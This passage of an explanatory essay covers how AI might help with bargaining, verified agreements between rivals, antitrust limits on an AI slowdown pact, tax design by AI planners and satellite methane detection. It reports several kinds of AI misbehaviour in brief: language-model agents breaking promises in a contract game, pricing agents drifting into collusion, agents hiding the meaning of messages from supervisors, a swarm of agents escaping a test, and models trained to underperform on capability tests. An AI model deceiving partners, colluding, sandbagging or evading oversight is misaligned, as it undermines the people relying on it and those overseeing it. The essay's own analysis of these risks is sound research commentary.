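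Agents would also find it harder to learn what their owners want. People selling a bicycle have some idea of what bicycles cost, but there is no going rate for putting up with diesel fumes. The interview that missed a snowboard might also miss a child's asthma. Claims about how much someone minds a noise are also harder to check than the condition of a phone. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which lets agents write their own contracts, reports that they perform poorly in asymmetric settings. This is a bad sign if the finding carries over to bargaining between a factory and its neighbours.

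This wouldn't be especially hard to test. Researchers could repeat Project Deal but make each sale cost some randomly chosen bystanders a sum of money hidden from the other participants. The bystanders' agents could demand payment for allowing the sale or offer payment to stop it. Because the researchers set the sums, they would know which sales should go ahead and could count how many did.

They could also run some sales with three bystanders and others with a hundred. Mailath and Postlewaite's result, that large groups almost never reach voluntary agreement, assumes that people exaggerate their losses whenever doing so benefits them. AI agents might reach agreement more often if they reported their owners' losses honestly, but each owner would then gain by switching to an agent that exaggerated.

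## Can AI help rivals make agreements they will keep?

An agreement to hold back lasts for months or years, whereas the sale of a bicycle is over once the money and the bicycle have changed hands. Each side gains by secretly breaking the agreement. The two factories on the lake would both prefer clean water, but if A stops dumping while B keeps dumping at night, A gets its worst possible result.

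To hold, such an agreement needs to define dumping clearly. Each factory needs a way to check on the other, preferably one that doesn't expose either's recipes or customers, and has to lose more by cheating than it gains. Every factory whose waste matters also has to join, because a third one could ruin the lake by itself. AI could help most with the checking, and to some extent with drafting terms and settling disputes, but it can't make a third factory sign.

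### How good the checking has to be

Because a factory gains 100 by dumping, a fine just above 100 deters it if inspectors catch every case. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed 200. False alarms push the fine up further, because a factory that sometimes pays for dumping it never did has less to gain from honesty:

smallest fine = 100 / (chance of catching a cheat − chance of fining an honest factory)

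Suppose the fines go to the government.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of fining an honest factory | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost to an honest factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 50% | 20% | 333 | 67 |

In the last row, each honest factory loses more to mistaken fines than the 50 it would lose if both dumped freely, so both would be better off with no agreement. If each fine were paid to the other factory instead, the mistaken fines would cancel out over time, but each factory would then profit from accusing the other.

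Better detection is most valuable against judgment-proof companies, which can't pay larger fines and so aren't deterred by them. For example, a factory worth only 500 will still dump if the chance of being caught is below 20%, however large the fine.

### An auditor that forgets what it read

Companies often refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn their secrets. One proposed solution is for two rivals to hire an AI auditor together. They first agree on a question, such as whether company A has trained any model above a certain size since March. The auditor reads A's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and sends both companies a short report with the answer, how complete its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the auditor's copy of A's records, whereas a human inspector would remember some of what they read.

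This is still a design, and the security it would need for high stakes doesn't exist yet. Company B has to trust that the auditor runs the agreed software, and each company has to trust that it leaks nothing to the other. Special hardware might eventually prove these things, but it can't prove that the records are genuine. Company A could forge a convincing archive, probably with AI's help, or train the forbidden model on rented computers that appear in none of its files. Sensible first uses are narrower, such as checking that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only documents it has a right to withhold.

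A companion proposal is cheap AI arbitration. Before two parties sign a contract, the software restates it and both confirm it has understood them. If they later have a dispute, the software collects the documents, interviews each side, gives a reasoned ruling and releases money they deposited at the start. A party that disagrees can pay a small fee for a second review, then a larger one for a human arbitrator, and can go to court as a last resort.

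Current models can do basic arbitration. This would help most where a lawyer costs more than the sum in dispute, as is true of most small contracts. The deposit also matters for the factories, because the fine can be taken from it without anyone having to pursue the factory that cheated. But an AI arbitrator is less reliable when the two sides send conflicting evidence about something physical, such as who put the waste in the lake.

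### What ARIA is paying for

The British research funder ARIA is backing some of these tools. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's thesis for the programme, describes agents that could make contracts with one another securely and without an intermediary. In one example, a lender's agent proves to a borrower that it has erased the financial history she shared, whereas today she has to trust the lender to erase it.

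The thesis relies on two technologies. Cryptography can let someone prove a fact about a document without showing the document, though it is still impractical for many uses. Secure chips can do similar jobs now, but with weaker guarantees.

ARIA also expects agents to make kinds of promises that people can't. An agent could bind itself in advance to a later action, or show a rival its code so that the rival could simulate what it will do. Factory A's agent could prove that it will keep the waste valve shut as long as B's agent does the same. But the agent's promise binds the company only if the company has no other way to act, and A's manager could replace the agent or run a hose to the lake.

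ARIA lists a budget of nearly £50 million on its *Scaling Trust* page. Much of the programme centres on the Arena, a physical site where AI agents will run small businesses, make payments and operate machines while hostile teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, so it has produced no results yet.

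### Broken promises on a small board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, from July 2026, tests contracts between AI agents in a simple game. Two copies of the same model play Red and Blue on a board of 16 squares, starting in the same corner. A player that reaches the opposite corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing. Stepping onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. Red starts with 14 red chips and no blue ones, and Blue starts with the reverse, so on many boards they need each other.

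In the main version of the game, players must promise each other chips rather than swap them up front. Red promises to give Blue a chip when Blue later steps onto a red square, but can then refuse. Suppose each needs two chips from the other. If both keep their promises and take the shortest route, each scores 70. If Red gets across and then refuses Blue the last chip, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 0.

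The researchers tried three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before the first move:

- A coded contract lists who will pay for which squares. The game then moves the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of chips it owes scores 0.
- A plain-language contract covers the same kind of promise, but it remains an ordinary conversation. Another model rereads it at each move and decides whether it applies.
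- A points contract leaves promises about squares unenforced. Instead, a player that reaches the goal hands over an agreed number of points, up to 20, so each may have a stake in the other's success.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models played 80 boards under each arrangement. The table gives averages.

| | No contract | Points | Plain language | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
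| Share of the best possible joint score | 77% | 78% | 75% | 89% |
| Games in which both players finished | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| Promises outside the contract that players broke | 32% | 30% | 33% | 29% |

Only the coded contract clearly helped, but it didn't make the models more trustworthy. They still broke 29% of the promises it didn't cover, though they made 38% fewer such promises. When players could swap chips immediately, with no promises or contract, they achieved 81% of the best joint score. Where immediate exchange is possible, it is a simpler way to get part of the contract's benefit.

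The gains also varied widely between models. The smaller Qwen model broke 94% of its promises without a contract, and the coded contract raised its joint score from 52% to 82% of the maximum. The larger Qwen model and GPT-4.1 gained 24 and 16 percentage points. The other three models' scores changed by two points or less. Haiku 4.5 had broken only 1% of its promises, so it had little to gain from enforcement. But one Llama model had broken 53%, and the contract didn't help it either, so broken promises can't have been the only problem.

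Plain-language contracts seem to have failed because the players relied on them too much. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player. Players with a coded contract arranged more help to fill the gap, while those with a plain-language contract more often cited it as a reason not to trade. Poor enforcement doesn't explain the failure, because the judging model made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves.

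### Why would the stronger side sign?

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. The coded contract raised Blue's average score on these boards by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Only 6% of these boards ended with both players doing better than they could have without any dealings. Red usually had little reason to sign. Similarly, a leading AI company may have little reason to join a pact that mainly helps its rivals catch up.

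How much the players can see also affects the terms. When GPT-4.1 negotiated points contracts on these boards, Red secured a net 12.9 points if both players could see each other's positions and chips, but only 5.1 if they couldn't. Red could demand more when it saw how badly Blue needed the deal. For the weaker party, this is a good argument for an auditor that answers one agreed question and reveals nothing else.

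Automatic enforcement is easy in this game because the software registers every move and holds all the chips. But companies act in private, and one could dispute whether a new model falls under the agreement or go bankrupt before paying the fine. Courts can enforce lawful contracts between companies, but they can't force a powerful state to pay. If one government catches another cheating, it can usually only retaliate or withdraw, and the prospect of withdrawal won't deter a state that expects to have won the race by then.

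The board has only 16 squares, so the players can list every promise in advance, but a contract about AI development would have to cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. The researchers expect coded contracts to do worse where events are hard to foresee. The game also had only two players, who met once, and five of the six models played each board a single time. Newer models might keep their promises more often or break them more cleverly.

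### Agreeing on which agents to send

Rivals could also reach an agreement earlier, when they choose their agents. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) points out that the best agent for one party depends on which agent the other uses. It proposes that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, influence these choices through bans, payments or recommendations.

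In their example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but gives its owner a larger share. The table gives three of the eight possible outcomes.

| Agents | First party gets | Second party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
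| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Without intervention, the parties end up in the first row, because the first party's dominant strategy is the cheap model and the second party's is the cheap model with the tool. Both would be better off in the third row, but each could then gain by switching to the cheap model. If the platform bans the tool, they move to the second row and the total rises by 0.67. But the second party loses 0.05, so it would oppose the ban unless the first party shared some of its 0.72 gain.

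Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of real bargaining between 13 language models. Allowing only Google's Gemini models, except for one outdated one, raised the total gains by 11%. With that model available, the parties could settle on a pair of agents that did worse than having no restriction. Discounts for parties that both followed a recommendation raised the total by 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original gains.

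The restriction to Gemini shows how delicate such rules are, and it is also the rule that a platform selling Gemini would like best. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can harm people outside the game, including the makers of banned tools, and suggest treating those people as players too. A mediator that earns money from one of the models would need outside supervision before anyone could trust its calculations.

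### Can AI companies lawfully slow down together?

AI developers face another obstacle, because a pact between competitors may be illegal. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them on 18 September. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced what customers get for their money. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slower pace and the heads of the other three companies publicly supported it.

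The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. As evidence of earlier coordination, the lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. But that pressure also makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, which is why the companies might need an agreement.

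The public messages of 12 September lacked most of what an agreement needs. They set no limit that a company could break and no penalty for breaking one. That may give the companies a good legal defence, but only because they had achieved so little. A pact with a firm limit, an auditor and a deposit would do far more for safety, but it would also be far easier to challenge. Good intentions might not protect it in court, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

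Amodei had expected this difficulty. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

Critics of the industry are suspicious of the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, which would favor whichever company was ahead. An article in Lawfare, by contrast, argues that legal uncertainty already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. It quotes one leading company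 as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

These positions are closer than they look, because "safety cooperation" covers very different things. OpenAI could tell Google how a swarm of agents escaped from a test without either company agreeing to sell less. But if the two agreed to release nothing before June, customers would wait longer and might pay more. Clear official guidance could cover sharing safety information without a general exemption. An agreement to delay releases restricts output, even if the reason is good, so it should need public approval of its actual terms.

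The government has so far chosen a weaker arrangement. On 29 September, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The accord brings several rivals together, but they face no fine for breaking a voluntary commitment, and no Chinese developer signed.

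Verification has gone a little further. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded outside evaluators it promised in September, who are supposed to examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are people, so a pact needn't wait for a perfect AI auditor. AI could help them search records that would take a human team months to read.

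Rivals would still need something to measure. A limit on the computing power used in training is fairly easy to write down, but a company that finds a better training method can build a more capable model within that limit. Limits based on test scores follow capability more closely, but a company could train its model to do badly on the test. A minimum delay between models is simple to check, but a company could make each new model a bigger improvement over the last. Combining several measures would make cheating harder but create more disputes for someone to settle.

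In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A law would bind every company in its jurisdiction, including those that refuse to sign a pact, and companies would not need to make a private deal. Agreement with other countries would still depend on verification that both sides trusted.

### The same tools could run a cartel

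Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high have the same problem as the two factories. Each can gain by secretly undercutting the others, and this temptation is one of the main reasons cartels break up. Because price-fixing is illegal, they also can't ask a court to enforce the deal. An auditor that reveals nothing to outsiders, combined with deposits that cheaters automatically lose, would solve both problems.

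Pricing software can raise prices even without an agreement. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in simulated markets. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically captured well over half of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually returned to the high price.

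Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish and two colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high those prices were.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from price patterns, so their finding is less certain than the simulation results, but it is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

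ARIA's thesis acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography might help them to "collude and cartelise against humans". It also states that agents can hide the true nature of their messages from anyone supervising them, which people can't do. That ability would help a cartel and is hard to reconcile with public oversight of a safety pact.

As a precaution, the companies could publish the terms of their agreement and give regulators the auditor's reports, while keeping their underlying records secret. The auditor could also refuse to answer any question about prices or customers. These rules would keep a legitimate agreement from turning into collusion, but a cartel could run similar software without them. Competition authorities will therefore need their own AI tools to look for suspicious patterns in prices.

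Regulators also cannot simply ban every agreement that raises prices. In the layoff trap described earlier, an agreement among all the firms to automate less would raise prices, but owners and workers would gain more than buyers lost. A regulator that looked only at prices would forbid it. Agreements to delay new AI models are even harder to judge, because a delay that gives researchers time to find a dangerous flaw also lets companies keep charging for the old model.

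## Can AI design better taxes and rules?

Regulators deciding which agreements to allow and governments setting taxes have to predict how companies will respond. Governments often discover the response only after a rule takes effect, when people have already found ways around it. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find out earlier by having an AI system test taxes on simulated people who learn to avoid them.

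### Workers who learn to avoid tax

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) began this work at the software company Salesforce with *The AI Economist*, a small simulated economy. Four workers walk around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker's score rises with coins, though every extra coin adds a little less, and falls with effort. A program called the planner sets an income tax with seven brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It has data on what they earn and own, but not on how skilled they are.

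The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and repeating those that raise a reward.

1. The workers first learn to earn a living without taxes. The most skilled worker ends up building houses, while the least skilled gather materials and sell them.
2. Taxes then arrive gradually, with the highest permitted rate climbing from 10% to 100%. Workers who met very high taxes at the start might learn that work never pays.
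3. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner chooses a rate for each bracket. The workers see the rates and decide what to do.
4. The workers shift towards whatever raised their own rewards, and the planner shifts towards whatever raised its score. They repeat the third and fourth steps until both settle down.

The workers and the planner have to learn together. If the workers never changed their habits, the planner would learn to take everything they earned and share it out equally, because the workers would keep building houses anyway.

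The workers also found a way to save tax that nobody had programmed. The planner charged a lower rate on some high incomes than on middle incomes, so the most skilled worker alternated between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70.

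### What the planner maximises

The planner's score is equality multiplied by the total number of coins. Equality is calculated from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| Coins held by the four workers | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.67 | 67 |
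| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 10, 20, 30, 400 | 460 | 0.14 | 67 |

With four workers, the formula amounts to adding up their coins with a weight of 2 for the poorest, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and zero for the richest. Making the richest worker ten times richer therefore leaves the score unchanged unless some of that income reaches the others. The score also ignores effort, so it is the same whether the workers earned their coins in a short day or a long one. These are political choices that are easy to miss in a phrase like "balancing equality and productivity".

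Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner's tax scored 16% higher than the next best, which came from a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and reduced output by 11%.

Saez's formula gives the best tax rate on the next coin someone earns at a given income:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + α*e*)

*G* is how much the government values an extra coin for people above that income, where the average for everybody is 1. α is large when many people earn about that much and few earn more, which means the tax discourages many people and collects from few. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which people's incomes fall when the share of each coin they keep falls by 1%.

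Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a revised version of *The AI Economist*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the simulated workers' incomes and taxes. If *G* is 0.2 and α is 2, this gives a tax rate of 31%. But the formula produced the best results with an elasticity of about 3, which gives a rate of 12%. Much of the discrepancy comes from trade. When the top worker faces a higher rate, she buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rates haven't changed. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes each person responds independently.

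The revised paper used the elasticity that worked best for Saez's formula, which made the comparison fairer. The planner's lead over the formula was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. In a much simpler economy without trade, where the formula should be right, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula. This is good evidence that the method works, at least when the simulation is correct.

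However, the taxes the planner found are hard to defend to voters. With four workers, it charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates on incomes above and below that range. Zheng and colleagues write that it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of such schedules.

The 2020 paper also tested the taxes on people, who played a similar game online in groups of four for real money. On equality times productivity, the AI-designed tax did about as well as Saez's formula and the US federal tax, and clearly beat only the game without taxes, so the 16% advantage did not carry over to people. It beat all three on a second measure, which subtracts effort and gives more weight to poorer players. The test may have put the planner at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to remove trading, which was the main reason it had beaten the formula. They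 also used a fixed tax schedule, while the planner could change its rates every year in the simulation. Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

### Citizens made from census data

The simulated workers in the AI Economist deal only with wood, stone and coins. In 2025, two groups replaced them with language models playing ordinary people.

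*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate 100 workers whose earning power matches American census data. Each has an age, an occupation and a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work based on its recent income and taxes. Another copy of the model acts as the planner and proposes changes to the tax brackets based on a summary of the results and the best tax schedule so far.

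The planner maximises the workers' total well-being, giving more weight to those with low incomes. In the version with biographies, well-being depends on income, hours worked and whether the model rates the character as satisfied with the tax. The entrepreneur, for example, wants to keep at least 65% of the next dollar earned. Dissatisfaction can halve a worker's well-being, so the planner gains a lot by satisfying preferences that a language model invented.

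The paper's main results don't support the improvement on Saez's formula claimed in its abstract. The planner's schedule raised well-being by 93% over current US rates, while a tuned version of the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers found the tuned schedule by making small changes to the planner's, so the planner at least provided a good starting point. The percentages mean little because well-being has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to everyone's well-being would change both figures.

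*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months. Each household decided how much to work and spend, and reviewed its past decisions every three months. A language model set taxes to balance equality and productivity. Its taxes had no clear advantage over Saez's formula or US taxes for the first 40 months, but had the best score in the last 40. Inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under Saez's formula.

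The two Salesforce papers and TaxAgent disagree about how taxes affect productivity. In the AI Economist, output is always highest without taxes. In TaxAgent, the economy without taxes has the lowest productivity, measured by average wealth, and unemployment above 10%. Either could match some real economy, but a government would need to know which one resembled its own before trusting the recommended rates.

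Researchers are still refining the planners and the simulated economies. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new kind of planner in the AI Economist's simulated economy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income to TaxAI, a simulator in which the government also learns how to tax wealth and consumption.

### A rule designed to win votes

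Zheng and colleagues answer complaints about the planner's goal by saying that users can replace it with any other. Someone still has to choose a goal, and Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried leaving more of that choice to the people affected. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI system to find a rule that a majority would vote for.

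Four players receive different numbers of coins, which are worth real money, and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among them. The researchers first recorded how people played and voted, and trained virtual players to imitate them. They then trained the AI system on these virtual players until it found a rule that won their votes. New groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a human-designed one, then voted for one of the two.

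In this invented example, the players put in 10 coins, so there are 16 to divide. The last three columns show what each player would receive under the three human-designed rules.

| Player's coins | Puts in | Equal shares | In proportion to coins put in | In proportion to the fraction put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
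| 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Equal shares reward the player who puts in nothing, while paying in proportion to coins put in preserves the rich player's head start. The AI's rule was closest to the last column, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It won roughly three in five votes against each of the three human-designed rules.

This is better evidence than a score in a simulation, because real people experienced the rule and chose it. But the researchers had settled much of the question in advance by choosing the game, the rival rules and the voting system. A majority can also vote to exploit a minority. When three of the four players start with less, a rule that favours them has an obvious advantage. Karten and colleagues saw an extreme case when they let three simulated workers elect their planner. Two of them kept electing each other, and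 the third ended up about 25% worse off.

### Simulated people and the Lucas critique

A planner trained on simulated people needs them to respond to money roughly as real people do. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested this with 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese tourist town, giving 20 of them 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two weeks later, those agents had spent 3% to 4% of the money by two estimates, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The comparison exaggerates the difference because studies of people usually cover months instead of weeks, but a planner trained on this town would learn to expect that giving people money hardly affects demand.

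The town's businesses also behaved strangely. Regmi and colleagues compared a low tourist season with one that had 12 times as many arrivals. Revenue was more than four times as high in the busier season, but wages hardly differed and owners changed only 0.3% of their prices. Replacing the language model with another changed every result they measured. The best tax for a population of one company's models might therefore be wrong for a population of another's, and it might not suit human beings either.

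Simulated groups also tend to drift towards agreement when real groups would keep disagreeing, according to research that *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites. This is a particular problem for simulated votes.

Better data would help. *Position* (2026), a paper about predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes a simulation of New York with 8.4 million agents that researchers checked against census and labour statistics. It says that simulated people can usefully be placed in futures for which no data exist, but warns that they may reflect the model's biases instead of the population. Matching today's statistics is much easier than predicting how people would respond to a new tax.

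The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of ordinary forecasts in 1976. He argued that a government can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from behaviour under an old one, because people act differently when the rules change. Records might show, for example, that people report 2% less income when a tax rises from 20% to 25%. At 60%, many more would find it worth paying an accountant to lower their tax, so the old figure would no longer help predict how much income people report.

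The revised *AI Economist* claims to escape this criticism because its workers learn new behaviour for each tax. That is a real advantage over a forecast with fixed habits, which would miss the trick of alternating good and bad years. But the workers can only learn behaviour that the programmers made possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's success depends on workers having no other way to respond. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income, set up a company or campaign against the tax. Firms could likewise escape the automation tax discussed earlier by moving abroad, and a simulation without a border would not show this.

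Language models are trained on text that covers accountants and tax havens, but the simulated workers in Karten and colleagues' study could only choose how many hours to work. Giving these workers more options would help. However, the training text on how people respond to taxes was written under existing taxes, so the models could still mispredict responses to new ones, which is the problem Lucas identified.

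A newer difficulty is that people may let AI agents choose their work for them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows why this would make taxes harder to judge. Suppose a tax rise leads a driver to work slightly less. If she had chosen her own hours, the last hour was barely worth working, so she loses almost nothing by giving it up. But if a delivery company's agent had been choosing her hours, the tax helps her if the agent had been pushing her to work too much and harms her further if it had been giving her too few shifts. The government sees the same fall in income in all three cases.

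Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 tests in which models chose someone's working hours. When told only to serve the worker, the models picked the best option every time. When given conflicting instructions, Claude mostly still picked the best option, GLM usually chose less work and GPT-mini usually chose more. A government would therefore need to inspect the agents as well as the tax returns to know whether a tax was helping.

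### Hayek's knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners face a deeper problem than bad forecasts, because the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words. No central authority could collect it all, so he thought the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions, with prices coordinating them.

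Acemoglu (2023) raised the possibility that AI has changed this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop the argument in detail in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They think AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, for example by learning from sales data which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. It can also process far more information than a human manager.

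Their model compares a chain that owns all its cafés with one whose managers own them. If a manager's local knowledge can't be passed on, she should own her café, because she then has more reason to invest in it. If AI can pass it on, central ownership wins when coordination is valuable enough. With ten cafés, it is sure to win if

λ > (10 / *K*) × (1 + 1.22α)

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's investment becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, *K* is how many cafés headquarters can track, and α is the share of the investment's value that the manager could get alone. Suppose α is 0.2. If headquarters can track five of the ten cafés, coordination has to make investment about 2.5 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters track all ten, 1.25 times is enough.

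In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields already used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people will keep an advantage in rare situations, and that the law or public opinion may reserve some decisions for humans. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow the other way, from the center to individual owners. AI could give an independent café owner the marketing and supply knowledge that a chain's headquarters has, so the owner would no longer need the chain. He also doubts that we can learn much about command economies from a model of who should own a café. In the model, café managers still sell to customers at market prices, whereas a national planner would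 have to do without market prices.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that some of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's market research in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one. A planner with perfect records of everyone's 1978 preferences would have made the same mistake as the market researchers. This is a strong argument for letting people start businesses without a planner's permission, even if planners have faster computers.

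The argument that central planners lack people's knowledge is much weaker against using AI to design a tax. An income tax leaves people free to use their own knowledge in deciding what to make and how hard to work, and Zheng and colleagues' planner worked without information about anyone's skill. A pollution tax likewise requires only a measure of the harm. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay similarly argued that complete central planning may be impossible, but existing planning could still improve a lot. The reader also warned that a state with better tools for watching people could do significant damage.

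### From simulation to law

No government appears to have adopted a tax or similar rule that an AI planner found in a simulation. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, but this is a different task from letting a planner choose tax rates. Zheng and colleagues state that they "do not endorse" their schedule for real economies, and their revised paper describes the results as not ready for use. They also warn that someone could design a future version to increase inequality and present the result as neutral advice from a computer.

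A finance ministry could already use the simulated taxpayers without the planner. It could write a tax in the usual way and, before parliament votes, reward AI agents for finding ways to pay less of it. An accountant could check each trick against the text of the law, so the agents wouldn't need to resemble real people. They would miss some loopholes, but the ministry could close the ones they found before the tax became law.

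## Can AI measure hidden harms well enough to charge for them?

To tax a harm, a government needs evidence of how much harm was done and who caused it, and that evidence must survive a challenge in court. Methane is a good test of whether AI can supply such evidence. The gas is invisible and leaks from oil and gas sites, coal mines and rubbish dumps, often in places inspectors rarely visit. It causes about a third of today's global warming.

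Methane is also the main ingredient of natural gas, so companies have some reason to stop leaks. At a gas price of $3 per million British thermal units, a tonne is worth about $160 to a company that can sell it, and nothing to an oil producer without a gas pipeline. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the climate damage at about $1,600 a tonne. A company that fixes a leak and sells the gas therefore gains only about a tenth of what the world gains.

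### Finding a plume

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. Some satellite instruments split the light reflected from the ground into hundreds of narrow bands, and conventional software compares each pixel with methane's absorption pattern. The resulting map shows where there seems to be extra methane, but it contains many errors because roads, solar panels and sand dunes can look like methane at these wavelengths.

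AI helps to separate real plumes from errors. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) describe the networks they built for the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs. Each network uses the methane map and an ordinary colour image of the same place to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a plume. It learned from plumes that analysts had outlined by hand. MARS averages the output of five networks trained from different random starting points, because they tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar terrain.

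Růžička and colleagues tested several methods on 200 full satellite images containing 311 plumes.

| Method | Plumes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every area above a fixed methane level | 225 | 79,273 |
| One network (average of five) | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 1,501 |

The combined neural networks missed a third of the plumes and raised about seven false alarms for each one they found. They are far too inaccurate to send out fines automatically, but they help analysts a great deal, because analysts can delete an image's false alarms with one click. In its first eleven months, the system processed 25,024 images. Analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks and notified governments or companies of 834 of them.

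UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and that it had flagged 80% to 85% of confirmed detections before an expert looked. The true share of methane leaks it catches must be lower, because that figure excludes leaks that both the AI and the analysts missed.

### Finding the owner

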